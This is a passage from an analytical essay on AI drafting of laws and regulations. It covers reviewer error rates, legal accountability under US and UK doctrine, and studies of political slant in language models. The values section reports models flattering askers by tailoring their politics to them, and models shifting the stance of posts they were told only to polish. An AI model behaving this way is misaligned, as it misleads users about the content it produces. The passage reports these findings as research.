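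Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. More senior staff and then the members vet those drafts. This is a fair defence of using AI on a single bill, but it is weaker over ten years because some of those interns become the senior staff. For this reason, Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, sees a danger in replacing entry-level lawyers. If beginners stop drafting, an office may end up with reviewers who have never drafted legislation themselves.

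### Write the policy instructions first

Warnings failed in both experiments that tested them, so reminding officials to be careful is unlikely to be enough. There is better support for changing the order of the work, so that the office writes down what the law should do before anyone asks a model for a draft. British ministries already do this when they instruct Parliamentary Counsel.

For the stolen meters, a few lines of written instructions would be enough. They would specify that the bill protects anyone who pays for water, including tenants, that the utility must replace the meter within 14 days, and that the household only has to report the loss to the utility. The AI draft's requirement for a police report would then conflict with a written instruction, and a reviewer could catch it in the same way as a wrong cross-reference. Written instructions thus let an ordinary error check find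 some policy choices.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of recording a judgment before seeing AI advice among trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in classroom scenarios, and half of the AI recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who recorded their own judgment first as for those who saw the advice first. If 40 per cent of answers were right in the advice-first group, about 56 per cent would be right in the other group.

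When the advice was good, judging first made no significant difference. The estimated effect was slightly negative, though, and with 218 people in its main analysis, including a group without AI, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest harm. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a better one. An office should therefore let staff change their instructions after seeing the draft, as long as they record the change and the reason.

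Fuller instructions also leave the model less to fill in. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model received only a number showing how much the writer agreed with a statement, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. No set of instructions will cover every question that comes up in drafting, so the reviewer should mark each provision that goes beyond them and ask the sponsor to decide on it.

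### Plant known errors

An office that relies on review should know how many errors its reviewers catch. It could insert known errors into some drafts and count how many the reviewers correct, much as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 94 per cent. If she finds 40 of 50, the range narrows to about 67 to 89 per cent, so a useful test has to run for months or include a group of reviewers.

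The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese proposed a related test to McQue, in which trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft legislation. Drafts with planted errors would work well for this, because the office would know where the errors were.

Planting wrong citations would test only whether reviewers catch errors. To test whether they reconsider policy, the office could plant a provision nobody requested, such as a $50 fee for a replacement meter, and see who asks where it came from. Whoever plants these items has to keep a list and remove them before the bill leaves the office.

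### Get an independent second draft

A second drafter who works from the same instructions without seeing the first draft can reveal choices that a reviewer would miss. If one draft requires a police report and the other requires nothing, the sponsor can see there is a decision to make. A one-page outline of who must do what, by when and with what penalty would expose most of the important differences, so the second drafter need not write the whole bill.

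Using a second model takes little effort, but two models may share the same tendencies. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted people's writing in the same direction on nearly every measure. Two drafts could both require a police report because older statutes often do, rather than because there is a good reason for it. For choices that matter, a person should write one of the two outlines.

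A second reviewer can also help, if the two work separately. In the 40-clause example, adding a second reviewer who independently catches 80 per cent of errors, as the first does, reduces the chance that an error survives from 15 per cent to 3. With two hurried reviewers who each catch half, the chance is 18 per cent, higher than with one careful reviewer. It rises further if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and skims.

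### Protect the time for review

More time should help people catch errors, but it only partly protects them from the assistant's influence. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote text that shifted 0.38 points towards the assistant's side on a scale from −1 to 1. Among people who took four to six minutes, the shift was still 0.20. The slower writers may have differed in other ways, so this comparison may overstate how much extra time reduces the influence.

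Managers may also use the time AI saves to assign more work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* raises the possibility that rising expectations absorb these hours, and recommends that employers track workload as well as output. An office could protect time for checking by limiting how many drafts one person may approve. If a careful check of a 40-clause bill takes four hours, ten bills fill a 40-hour week. Someone who has to approve thirty in that week has 80 minutes for each, a third of the time a careful check takes.

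## Who answers for a law or regulation that AI drafted?

Even careful reviewers miss things, so some AI-drafted provisions will become law without anyone having thought about them. Suppose the stolen-meter bill passes with its police-report requirement. A tenant reports the theft of her meter to the utility but not to the police, and the utility charges her for a new one.

An AI-drafted bill might require a theft victim to go to the police to avoid a charge. Political accountability means that the victim and other voters can vote out the legislators who passed the bill. Legal accountability means that a court can strike the text down. Answerability means that someone can explain the choices in the bill, such as why the victim has to go to the police.

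Using AI to draft a law does not formally change political accountability, because the same legislators still stand for re-election. It most weakens their ability to explain the law, since a sponsor may know only that a requirement was in the draft. Voting also becomes a weaker check, because voters cannot easily judge a choice that nobody remembers making. Legal accountability depends on the type of text. Courts ask very little about how a legislature wrote a statute, but they require a US agency to give reasons for a regulation.

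### Why a vote makes the text law

A bill becomes a statute because the legislature passes it in the required way, whoever wrote it. The US Constitution requires both chambers to approve a bill and present it to the President, but has no rule about who writes it. In *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that a tariff act was invalid because the signed version left out a section that Congress had passed. The Supreme Court accepted the signatures of the two chambers' presiding officers as conclusive proof that Congress had passed the signed text. In Britain, the House of Lords also refused, in *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), to investigate a claim that the railway board had misled Parliament into passing an act.

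If authorship could invalidate a statute, every law a lobbyist drafted would be open to legal challenge, and nobody could rely on the statute book.

Courts do not require legislatures to give reasons for their laws. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law as irrational, a US court upholds it if the judge can think of a plausible reason for it, even one that no legislator had in mind. If a tenant challenged a requirement to file a police report, for example, the judge could suppose that such reports deter false claims and uphold it. For most statutes, the main remedy for a bad AI-drafted clause is therefore to persuade the legislature to change it or to elect new legislators.

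AI drafting may weaken one of the remaining legal challenges to a law. A US law that is neutral on its face but harms one racial group generally violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if the legislature intended the harm. If a model added the harmful clause and no legislator noticed its effect, a challenger may be unable to prove intent.

### What did the legislature mean?

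Suppose a law requires a tenant to have a "police report", and she phoned the police, who gave her an incident number but never wrote a report. A court has to decide whether her call satisfies the law. Many judges would ask what the legislature intended, but no legislator chose the words "police report", because an AI model produced them in reply to a request that didn't mention the police.

Judges who read intent from the legislative process can still do so when AI drafted the law. Few legislators write their own bills, so these judges have always looked for the intent of the people who adopted the text. Committee reports, debates and rejected amendments show which problem those people wanted to solve. If the committee report explains that the bill protects households from paying for thefts, a judge can accept the phone call, because a stricter reading would defeat that purpose.

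This works better for a law's general purpose than for its details. The record may show why legislators wanted the bill but not mention police reports, because nobody discussed them. The record is also less useful if AI wrote it. New Zealand has tested AI-written explanatory notes, which courts sometimes consult. A judge who relied on such a note to interpret an AI-drafted law would be using one model's text to work out what legislators meant by another model's text. The note would still have some value if legislators had read it before they voted.

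Textualists, most famously the late Justice Antonin Scalia, ask what the words would have meant to a reasonable reader when the law passed. They don't rely on the author's intention, so AI drafting seems to cause them less trouble. But some of their rules of interpretation work best when the drafter chose words carefully. For example, judges usually presume that different wording means something different. If section 2 requires a "police report" and section 6 a "notice to the police", a judge may conclude that a phone call satisfies only section 6, even though a model may have varied the phrase for no reason. Human drafters do this too, and textualists can reply that the presumption describes how people read laws, whatever the drafter intended.

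Textualism and purposivism differ most when a law's words lead to a result nobody wanted. A textualist judge would generally enforce a requirement that legislators hadn't noticed and leave them to repeal it, while a judge who looks for the law's purpose has more room to soften it. This difference matters more as legislators pass more provisions without reading them.

Even if the office kept the sponsor's typed request, a judge has little reason to treat it as the legislature's intention, because the other members never saw it. An office could give the request more weight by publishing its drafting instructions with the bill, so that all members have the same explanation when they vote.

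### The reasons an agency must give

Voters cannot remove the officials who write regulations, so the law imposes stricter requirements on these officials than on legislators. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs US rulemaking, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Two Supreme Court cases explain much of what this standard requires.

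In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the Transportation Department had acted arbitrarily in repealing a requirement that new cars have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The department had cancelled the requirement in 1981, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts and that many drivers would detach them. The Court found that even if the department was right about the belts, it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

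The Court also said that a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that language models are prone to similar errors, such as misstating evidence or missing part of a long record.

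*Chenery* (1943) concerned a Securities and Exchange Commission order that stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had based the order on earlier court decisions, which the Supreme Court found did not support it. The Court refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission might have used, because courts must judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Commission then reached the same result by citing its own experience, and the Court upheld its order in 1947. Losing in court can therefore force an agency to find better reasons without changing its decision.

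Because lawyers cannot add reasons later, agencies try to include every reason at the start. The APA requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, describe how judge-made doctrines have made these statements much longer. Language models can easily produce long explanations that sound careful.

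### When officials choose and AI writes the reasons

Suppose the housing secretary decides in March to end yearly boiler inspections because landlords dislike them. In April her staff have a model write a 40-page preamble arguing that the inspections cost more than they save.

The rule might well survive in court. A judge applying *State Farm* would check whether the preamble addresses the evidence, the main objections and the alternatives, such as inspections every two years. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the final rule does all this, unless something else makes the judge suspicious. *Chenery* is no obvious obstacle either, because the agency publishes the preamble with the rule. Agency lawyers have always written justifications for the rules officials prefer.

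The Supreme Court applied a limit in 2019, when it reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The Court rejected his explanation as contrived because the evidence showed that he had wanted the question first and then looked for a reason. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that simply approves a model's reasoning risks the same outcome. But the challengers in the census case had internal documents, and opponents of the boiler repeal would need proof of the March decision and the April request to the model.

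Challengers could also argue that the secretary had prejudged the matter. The test is whether an official has an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met it. They suggest AI might change this, because a model's instructions can prevent it from ever agreeing with a critic. This argument is strong if only the model reads and answers the public comments, but much weaker if the secretary reads the fire chief's comment about gas leaks and could still change her mind.

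### When the model chooses the result

Now suppose her staff give the model accident data and ask what to do. It recommends an inspection every three years, and the secretary signs the rule.

*Chenery* is a greater obstacle here because it requires the agency to disclose the grounds on which it acted. If the agency chose three years because the model recommended it, a preamble about accident rates conceals the real ground. Asking the model for an explanation does not solve the problem because, as Jones and Ünel observe, staff may be unable to confirm that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. But if the secretary studies the accident data and adopts the interval for reasons she can defend, those reasons become the agency's own. The model has then done the work of a junior analyst, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*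 points out that senior officials have always delegated work to fallible subordinates.

*State Farm* also requires the agency to consider alternatives. Jones and Ünel think an agency has a stronger legal position if the model proposes three standards, with their advantages and drawbacks, and officials choose one than if officials adopt a single proposal without further explanation. This helps only if the list includes the important alternatives. A model that offered intervals of one, two and three years would leave out carbon monoxide alarms, and the Transportation Department lost *State Farm* because it had failed to consider an option.

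Courts already make agencies explain the mathematical models behind their rules. In a 1981 case about pollution from coal-fired power plants, the federal appeals court in Washington insisted that the agency, "rather than the computer", must answer for the policy it chooses. From such cases, Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it tested the output and why it trusts the results. This would be hard to do, because an agency can publish the equations of a pollution model but cannot give a comparable account of how a chatbot reached its recommendation. The inference is reasonable, but Ascher wrote in Tech Policy Press in February 2026 that the arguments against rubber-stamping are "untested".

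### What have courts decided?

The closest rulings so far, both from 2026, concern grants rather than regulations. On 7 May, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York permanently blocked the government from enforcing its mass termination of humanities grants (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*). DOGE employees had used ChatGPT to label projects as diversity work. McMahon criticised their prompts as ill-defined, according to the Miami Herald. She also found, CBS News reports, that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE officials had no statutory authority to carry them out.

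McMahon also wrote that using AI does not excuse unconstitutional conduct. But the government would probably have lost even if interns had written the labels instead of a chatbot. The finding on authority may matter more for AI-drafted rules, because Congress gives the power to make a rule to a particular official. If DOGE employees could not exercise the humanities agency's power, it is hard to see how a model could exercise a secretary's. An agency would reply that the secretary exercised that power herself when she signed the rule.

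The other case bore more directly on the question of reasons. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that HHS's funding notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the plaintiffs looked them up. Two did not seem to exist, and three had never appeared in the journals HHS named. HHS cited one article on adolescents' decisions, but the real article it may have meant was about infections among adults with several partners.

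On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and temporarily blocked the new conditions. He found them "likely arbitrary and capricious" (Techdirt, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, 2026). Earlier funding cuts stayed in place (Ertelt, *Judge Lets Trump Admin Defund Planned Parenthood's Sex Ed Programs for Now*, 2026).

Cooper inferred that AI was involved, but his decision did not depend on that inference. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. An official who invented the studies without AI would have had the same problem. The ruling fits Jones and Ünel's prediction that courts will judge the text and its evidence rather than the tool used to write it.

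Winning in court may also achieve less in future. In October 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a regulation for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges can't do that, a tenants' group that wins its case against the boiler repeal might protect only its own members.

### Why a challenger may never find out

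The plaintiffs caught HHS because it is easy to check whether a cited article exists, but a model that cites real studies leaves no such clue. The law professor Bridget Dooling builds a broader argument on this problem in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

To argue that an agency misused AI, a challenger has to know which rule the AI drafted. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and AI-written text can pass undetected. If the challenger sues anyway, the court presumes that officials have carried out their duties properly, a principle called the presumption of regularity. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of its process, record and reasons, although some have recently become more sceptical.

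A challenger who suspects that a secretary signed a model's text unread may be unable to prove it. Judges normally review a rule on the record that the agency compiled, and they want strong evidence of bad faith before they let anyone question officials or search their files. But the evidence that the secretary didn't read the text would be in those files.

Presuming that officials did their job makes sense when exceptions are rare. If they rubber-stamp AI text in one rule out of 100, a court that relies on this presumption is wrong once, but if they do it in 30, the court is wrong 30 times and may be unable to tell from the rules themselves which ones were rubber-stamped. Nobody knows the real figure. Dooling concludes that humans should make policy decisions but that current law may be unable to ensure that they do.

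### Did the public ever know who wrote the rules?

Regulations have never had named authors. Contractors draft some of them, and lobbyists supply wording for others. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that judges should not probe how a cabinet secretary had reached a decision. Dooling accepts that the public did not know who wrote what, and thinks this was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors have weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI "undermines it completely".

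A comparison with contractors supports part of her argument. A firm that drafts a regulation has a contract, an invoice and employees who know what they wrote. Brookings counted such firms from contract data. An official who prompts a model alone may be the only person who knows that AI was used, and the same general software licence covers both checking grammar and drafting an entire preamble, so it doesn't show which was done. The public learned of the Transportation Department's plan from employees who had seen a demonstration. Fewer people would be able to report such a practice once it became routine.

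Written reasons are also weaker evidence of thought than they used to be. Forty pages on boiler safety once showed that someone had spent weeks on the subject, even if the conclusion was wrong. Tara Aida, whom Skerry quotes, argues that the law may be mistaken to treat the written word "as a proxy for intellectual engagement" now that models can produce text with little effort. The reply that rules were always anonymous does not address this loss.

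But "completely" is too strong. If an official sets the policy, reads the important comments and corrects the model's draft, the agency controls the rule at least as well as when a contractor writes it. The fact that agencies can use AI does not show that officials have stopped doing these things.

For a minor rule, it may not matter who wrote the preamble if it cites real evidence and answers the serious objections, because the public then seems to get what the APA is meant to provide. The boiler rule needs more than that, since a guess that inspections prevent 10 deaths a year looks the same on the page as a measured figure. A court will rarely redo the analysis. It relies on officials having asked where the number came from, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether they did.

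### Requests for disclosure

One way around the problem is to ask about AI use before the rule is final. Governing for Impact, the group Ascher works for, did this when it commented on a rule proposed by the federal personnel office. *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists the group's questions, including whether the office had used AI, which product and prompts it had used, what the AI produced and how staff had checked it. Ascher relies on cases that require agencies to disclose the critical facts and methods behind a proposal. He concedes that these cases may not cover every use of AI, but thinks agencies must at least give a reasoned response to such a comment. If an agency falsely denied using AI and the truth came out, the denial would be useful evidence of bad faith.

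Others have turned to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking* describes two lawsuits the legal nonprofit filed against the Education Department in September and October 2025 over AI's suspected role in handling public comments. The group sued again in June 2026, after the department had left five more requests, two of them about rulemaking, unanswered for about three months (Student Defense, 2026). Democracy Forward sued four agencies in October 2025 to obtain the instructions, inputs and outputs of AI tools used to repeal regulations or review comments on them. According to Skerry, that case was still unresolved in May 2026.

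An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a public records request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. At that pace, someone who files a request on the day a proposal appears would get an answer nearly four months after a 60-day comment period closes. Agencies may also withhold many internal drafts, and they could argue that a model's output counts as one. Courts have not settled whether the records law applies to DOGE, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review an order allowing limited fact-finding on that question, according to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*.

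These lawsuits seek access to records, so a win would give the public documents but would not decide whether the agency had used AI lawfully. They are useful to a challenger mainly because a single prompt in those documents, such as "write reasons for ending inspections", could be enough to make a judge look further.

### How Britain assigns responsibility

In Britain, a minister answers to Parliament for the work of the department's officials, and the courts have built a legal rule on this. In *Carltona* (1943), a company objected that an official rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's, because ministers cannot take every decision themselves and must answer to Parliament for their officials.

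It is less clear that the *Carltona* rule covers software. In the Social Security Act 1998, Parliament expressly allowed computers to make certain benefit decisions, provided that an official is responsible for the computer's operation. This suggests that Parliament did not want to rely on *Carltona* alone. AI drafting is an easier case because a minister who signs a regulation takes responsibility for it, regardless of how it was drafted.

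British ministers do not generally have to publish a US-style preamble that answers every significant objection, so weak AI-written reasons are less likely to lead a court to strike down a regulation than in the United States. A court can still do so if the minister exceeded the powers Parliament gave, acted irrationally or ran an unfair consultation. Once a case is under way, the department has a duty of candour and must give the court a full and honest account of how it reached the decision. A challenger may therefore learn about AI's role without first proving bad faith, although the department's own lawyers initially judge what is relevant.

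Members of Parliament can also question the minister. The answers can be narrow, as when the science department said that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation but did not mention its officials. But a member can ask again about the officials, and a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign. The United States has no such regular question time for cabinet secretaries, so an American tenant who wants to know why boiler inspections ended lacks this route to an answer.

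Still, a minister can explain only what the department knows. If nobody kept the prompt and the official who accepted a clause requiring a police report has changed jobs, the minister may take full responsibility for the clause but be unable to explain it.

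## Whose values does an AI system bring to a draft?

When instructions are vague, the model fills the gaps, and many of the choices it makes in doing so are political. If nobody in a ministry can explain why a clause requires a police report, the ministry can't say whose preference the clause expresses.

### One request, several possible bills

Suppose a legislator's aide asks a model for "a bill that makes landlords give fair notice before an eviction" and gets this back:

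> A landlord shall give a tenant under a written lease 30 days' notice before seeking an eviction. A tenant who claims that the notice did not arrive must prove it. A landlord who fails to give notice shall pay the tenant $500.

The request did not settle any of these points, and other answers would have fitted it equally well.

| Question | The draft's answer | Another answer that fits the request |
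|---|---|---|
| Whom does the bill protect? | Tenants with a written lease | Anyone who pays to live there, including lodgers |
| Who has to prove whether the notice arrived? | The tenant | The landlord |
| What happens if the landlord gives no notice? | He pays $500 | The eviction is void |

If the letter got lost and neither side has evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. This draft puts the burden on the tenant, so she would lose her home. If the landlord bore it, he would have to send a second letter and wait another 30 days. The penalty matters just as much, because a landlord who could let the flat to someone else for $300 more a month would earn back the $500 in less than two months and might treat it as a fee for skipping the notice.

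Landlords' and tenants' groups would fight over all three answers if they noticed them.

### Where the choices come from

A model tends to supply whatever similar documents in its training text usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested this by hiding clauses of contracts and asking models to infer their content. The models were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with about half for lay people. Differently trained models repeatedly gave the same answer. About two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals, and the rest from the contract's own wording.

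The usual term in a contract is often what the parties wanted. But a legislator who introduces an eviction bill generally wants to change the usual rule, so a conventional clause may defeat the bill's purpose.

The developer shapes the model further after this stage. It pays people to rate answers, writes guidelines on how to treat contested subjects, among other matters, and trains the model to follow them. A company that builds a product on the model can then add its own standing instructions, which users rarely see. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations agreed with pro-life posts on abortion more often than with pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline from X, which they could do because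 X had published how the feature works. A vendor that runs a parliament's chatbot could shift the chatbot's drafts just as easily, perhaps without meaning to.

What users say about themselves can also affect a draft, even when it has nothing to do with the bill. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six leading models standard political tests and varied only what the asker said about who they were. Across 30,990 responses, the models' apparent politics depended partly on the asker. An aide who mentions that she works for a conservative senator may therefore get a different eviction bill than an aide who mentions working for a liberal one. This is partly desirable, since voters elected the senator for his views, but the model is guessing his position on burdens of proof and may guess wrong.

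### How to measure alignment with the electorate

An AI system is aligned with the electorate to the degree that the choices in its output fit what the voters concerned want or would accept. The best-known measure comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, it compared the public's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to the same options.

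Suppose the question is how much harder the law should make evictions, with four answers from "much harder" to "no harder".

| Answer | Public | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Much harder | 40% | 10% |
| 2. Somewhat harder | 30% | 20% |
| 3. Slightly harder | 20% | 30% |
| 4. No harder | 10% | 40% |

The distance between the two columns is the least movement that turns one into the other. Here, 30 per cent of the model's answers must move three steps, from answer 4 to answer 1, which adds 0.9. Another 10 per cent must move one step, from answer 3 to answer 2, which adds 0.1 and brings the total distance to 1. The largest possible distance is 3, when everyone on one side picks answer 1 and everyone on the other picks answer 4. To get the score, the researchers divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which here gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. They then average the scores over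 all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Counting steps makes sense because "somewhat harder" is closer to "much harder" than "no harder" is. But a model can score high without reflecting the range of public opinion. A model that always answered "somewhat harder" would score 0.73 on this question, higher than the model in the table, even though 70 per cent of the public chose a different answer.

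A middle answer may even be the right result for a bill. A survey can record four opinions, but a law needs one notice period, and a middle answer is at least not far from most people's views. The score is more useful for detecting a model whose answers consistently fall to one side of public opinion than for choosing what a bill should say.

On average, the models' views matched those of Americans about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change match each other. All 60 demographic groups in the survey were closer to the overall public than any of the models was. Training on human feedback also appears to have changed the models' politics. OpenAI's davinci, which had no such training, scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The later text-davinci-003, which had it, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.66 with the conservatives and 0.71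 with the liberals. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

These models are now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the numbers. A 2026 study in Chile, *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used a different test, in which people and models chose between pairs of policy proposals. The models agreed with people's choices between 53 and 61 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A simple prediction based on each proposal's popularity did better. An office that wants to know what voters prefer should look for a poll before asking a chatbot.

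### Which way do models lean?

Most tests place language models left of centre. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used requests that resemble what people type, such as "write a blog about" followed by one of 212 political issues. On 180 of the issues, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and for or against on 111, including some that are hardly controversial, such as domestic violence. On a subset of 20 issues with data on voters' opinions, all eight models tested were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

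Newer models also lean left, but to differing degrees. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument in 61 per cent of its answers on economic questions, compared with 52 per cent for Grok 4. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that found the most popular chatbots were centrist or left of centre. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which Americans saw a leftward slant in many models' answers, and an earlier comparison in which AI-written text resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans.

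However, a model that agrees with left-wing principles may not support left-wing laws. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and their answers were closest to those of left-wing parties. He then gave leading models the government's summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Eight models answered often enough to analyse, and most of them agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. On average, these eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centre party in the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referendums.

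Barmettler's most convincing explanation is that models become more cautious when they see a specific bill, which moves them away from Switzerland's left-wing parties because those parties support more proposals for change. In the two most extreme cases, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, largely regardless of whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. In lawmaking, this tendency would favour whoever benefits from existing law.

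Using real bills does not always remove the lean, though. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found consistent centre-left tendencies, even when the questions were reworded. Parliamentary motions are often closer to statements of principle than Swiss referendum proposals are, which may explain part of the difference. For now, it seems safest to assume that the lean depends on the task, so a model's score on a political questionnaire is a poor guide to how it would lean when drafting an eviction bill.

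### Slant in policy work

Few researchers have looked for slant in the documents that officials write. The closest evidence comes from Spangher and colleagues, who compared models' feedback on 558 proposed US regulations with public comments. Where a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether the two took the same side.

Most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-5 agreed with 68 per cent of industry's points and 61 per cent of the unions'. The gap was larger for an open model from Meta, which agreed with 47 per cent of the government bodies' points and 26 per cent of the unions'. A left-wing lean on questionnaires would suggest the opposite pattern. Human commenters also tended to disagree with the unions, but less than the models did.

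The models' choice of arguments explains much of the result. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. Of GPT-5-mini's points, 60 per cent were about procedure and 4.5 per cent were about what is right or fair, compared with 26.6 per cent of people's. It proposed changes to the rule in 86 per cent of its points and opposed it in 5 per cent, while people opposed it in 30 per cent of theirs. Given the eviction bill, such a model might suggest a standard form for the notice without addressing whether it is right to evict a family in winter.

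This study measures fit with the organised interests and motivated individuals who submit comments, not with the electorate. It still shows that a draft can favour one side by treating a moral dispute as an administrative matter, which a questionnaire would miss.

A model can change the position a text takes even when asked only to polish it. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models improve people's posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the meaning. The models still moved the posts in particular directions, for example towards support for gun control. These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' own stated opinions. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but made people's posts less favourable. Asking a model for its opinions therefore cannot replace testing the text it writes.

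### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers have begun to publish their own tests. OpenAI issued guidelines for defining political bias in 2025, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test called *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which *NewsBench* (2026) cites. The test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and checks whether the model helps with both equally thoroughly and willingly.

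This is a good test for a speechwriter's assistant. A conservative aide and a liberal aide who both know what they want should get bills of equal quality. But the test doesn't cover the aide who asked for "fair notice" without taking a side. A model could treat both sides' explicit requests equally and still put the burden of proof on tenants whenever a request doesn't say who should bear it.

To find such defaults, a developer or a parliament could collect 50 vague requests for bills, run each one 100 times and count the answers to questions like those in the first table. If 90 of 100 eviction bills put the burden on the tenant, counsel would know to raise the point with every sponsor. Sponsors may not correct the defaults unprompted, since the writers Röttger and colleagues studied rarely edited what AI wrote for them.

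Developers also can't simply train a model until it scores as neutral. According to the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer*, research shows that training models to be more truthful can produce a left-leaning bias, so removing the bias could make them less accurate. What counts as neutral also depends on the country, since the middle of American politics would be well to the right in Norway.

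### What voters want may not add up

Even a perfect measure of public opinion would not tell a drafter what to write, because voters disagree and their majorities can contradict each other. Suppose the eviction bill also gives tenants free lawyers. The state can pay for them only by raising taxes or cutting other services. Three equally large groups of voters hold these views:

| | Free lawyers? | Higher taxes? | Cuts elsewhere? |
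|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

A majority wants free lawyers, but majorities also reject both ways of paying for them, even though each group's own views are consistent. A model that matched the public on each question would write an unworkable bill. Someone has to decide which majority to disappoint, and making such decisions is a large part of a legislator's job.

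People also disagree about how closely legislators should follow public opinion. Some see a representative as a delegate who should vote as constituents wish. Others see a trustee who owes constituents independent judgement, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took a position between the two in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), arguing that representatives may go against their constituents' wishes, but not habitually, and that they owe constituents a good explanation when they do.

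A model that predicts public opinion accurately could help a delegate, but not a trustee, because the prediction leaves out the judgement that voters chose the trustee for. Many voters also choose a party for its programme. If a party won an election by promising to make evictions easier, its bill should reflect that promise, and a model that pulled the text towards the national average would undermine the election result. The sponsor's instructions should therefore take priority over any estimate of what the public wants, as long as the sponsor defends the bill in public.

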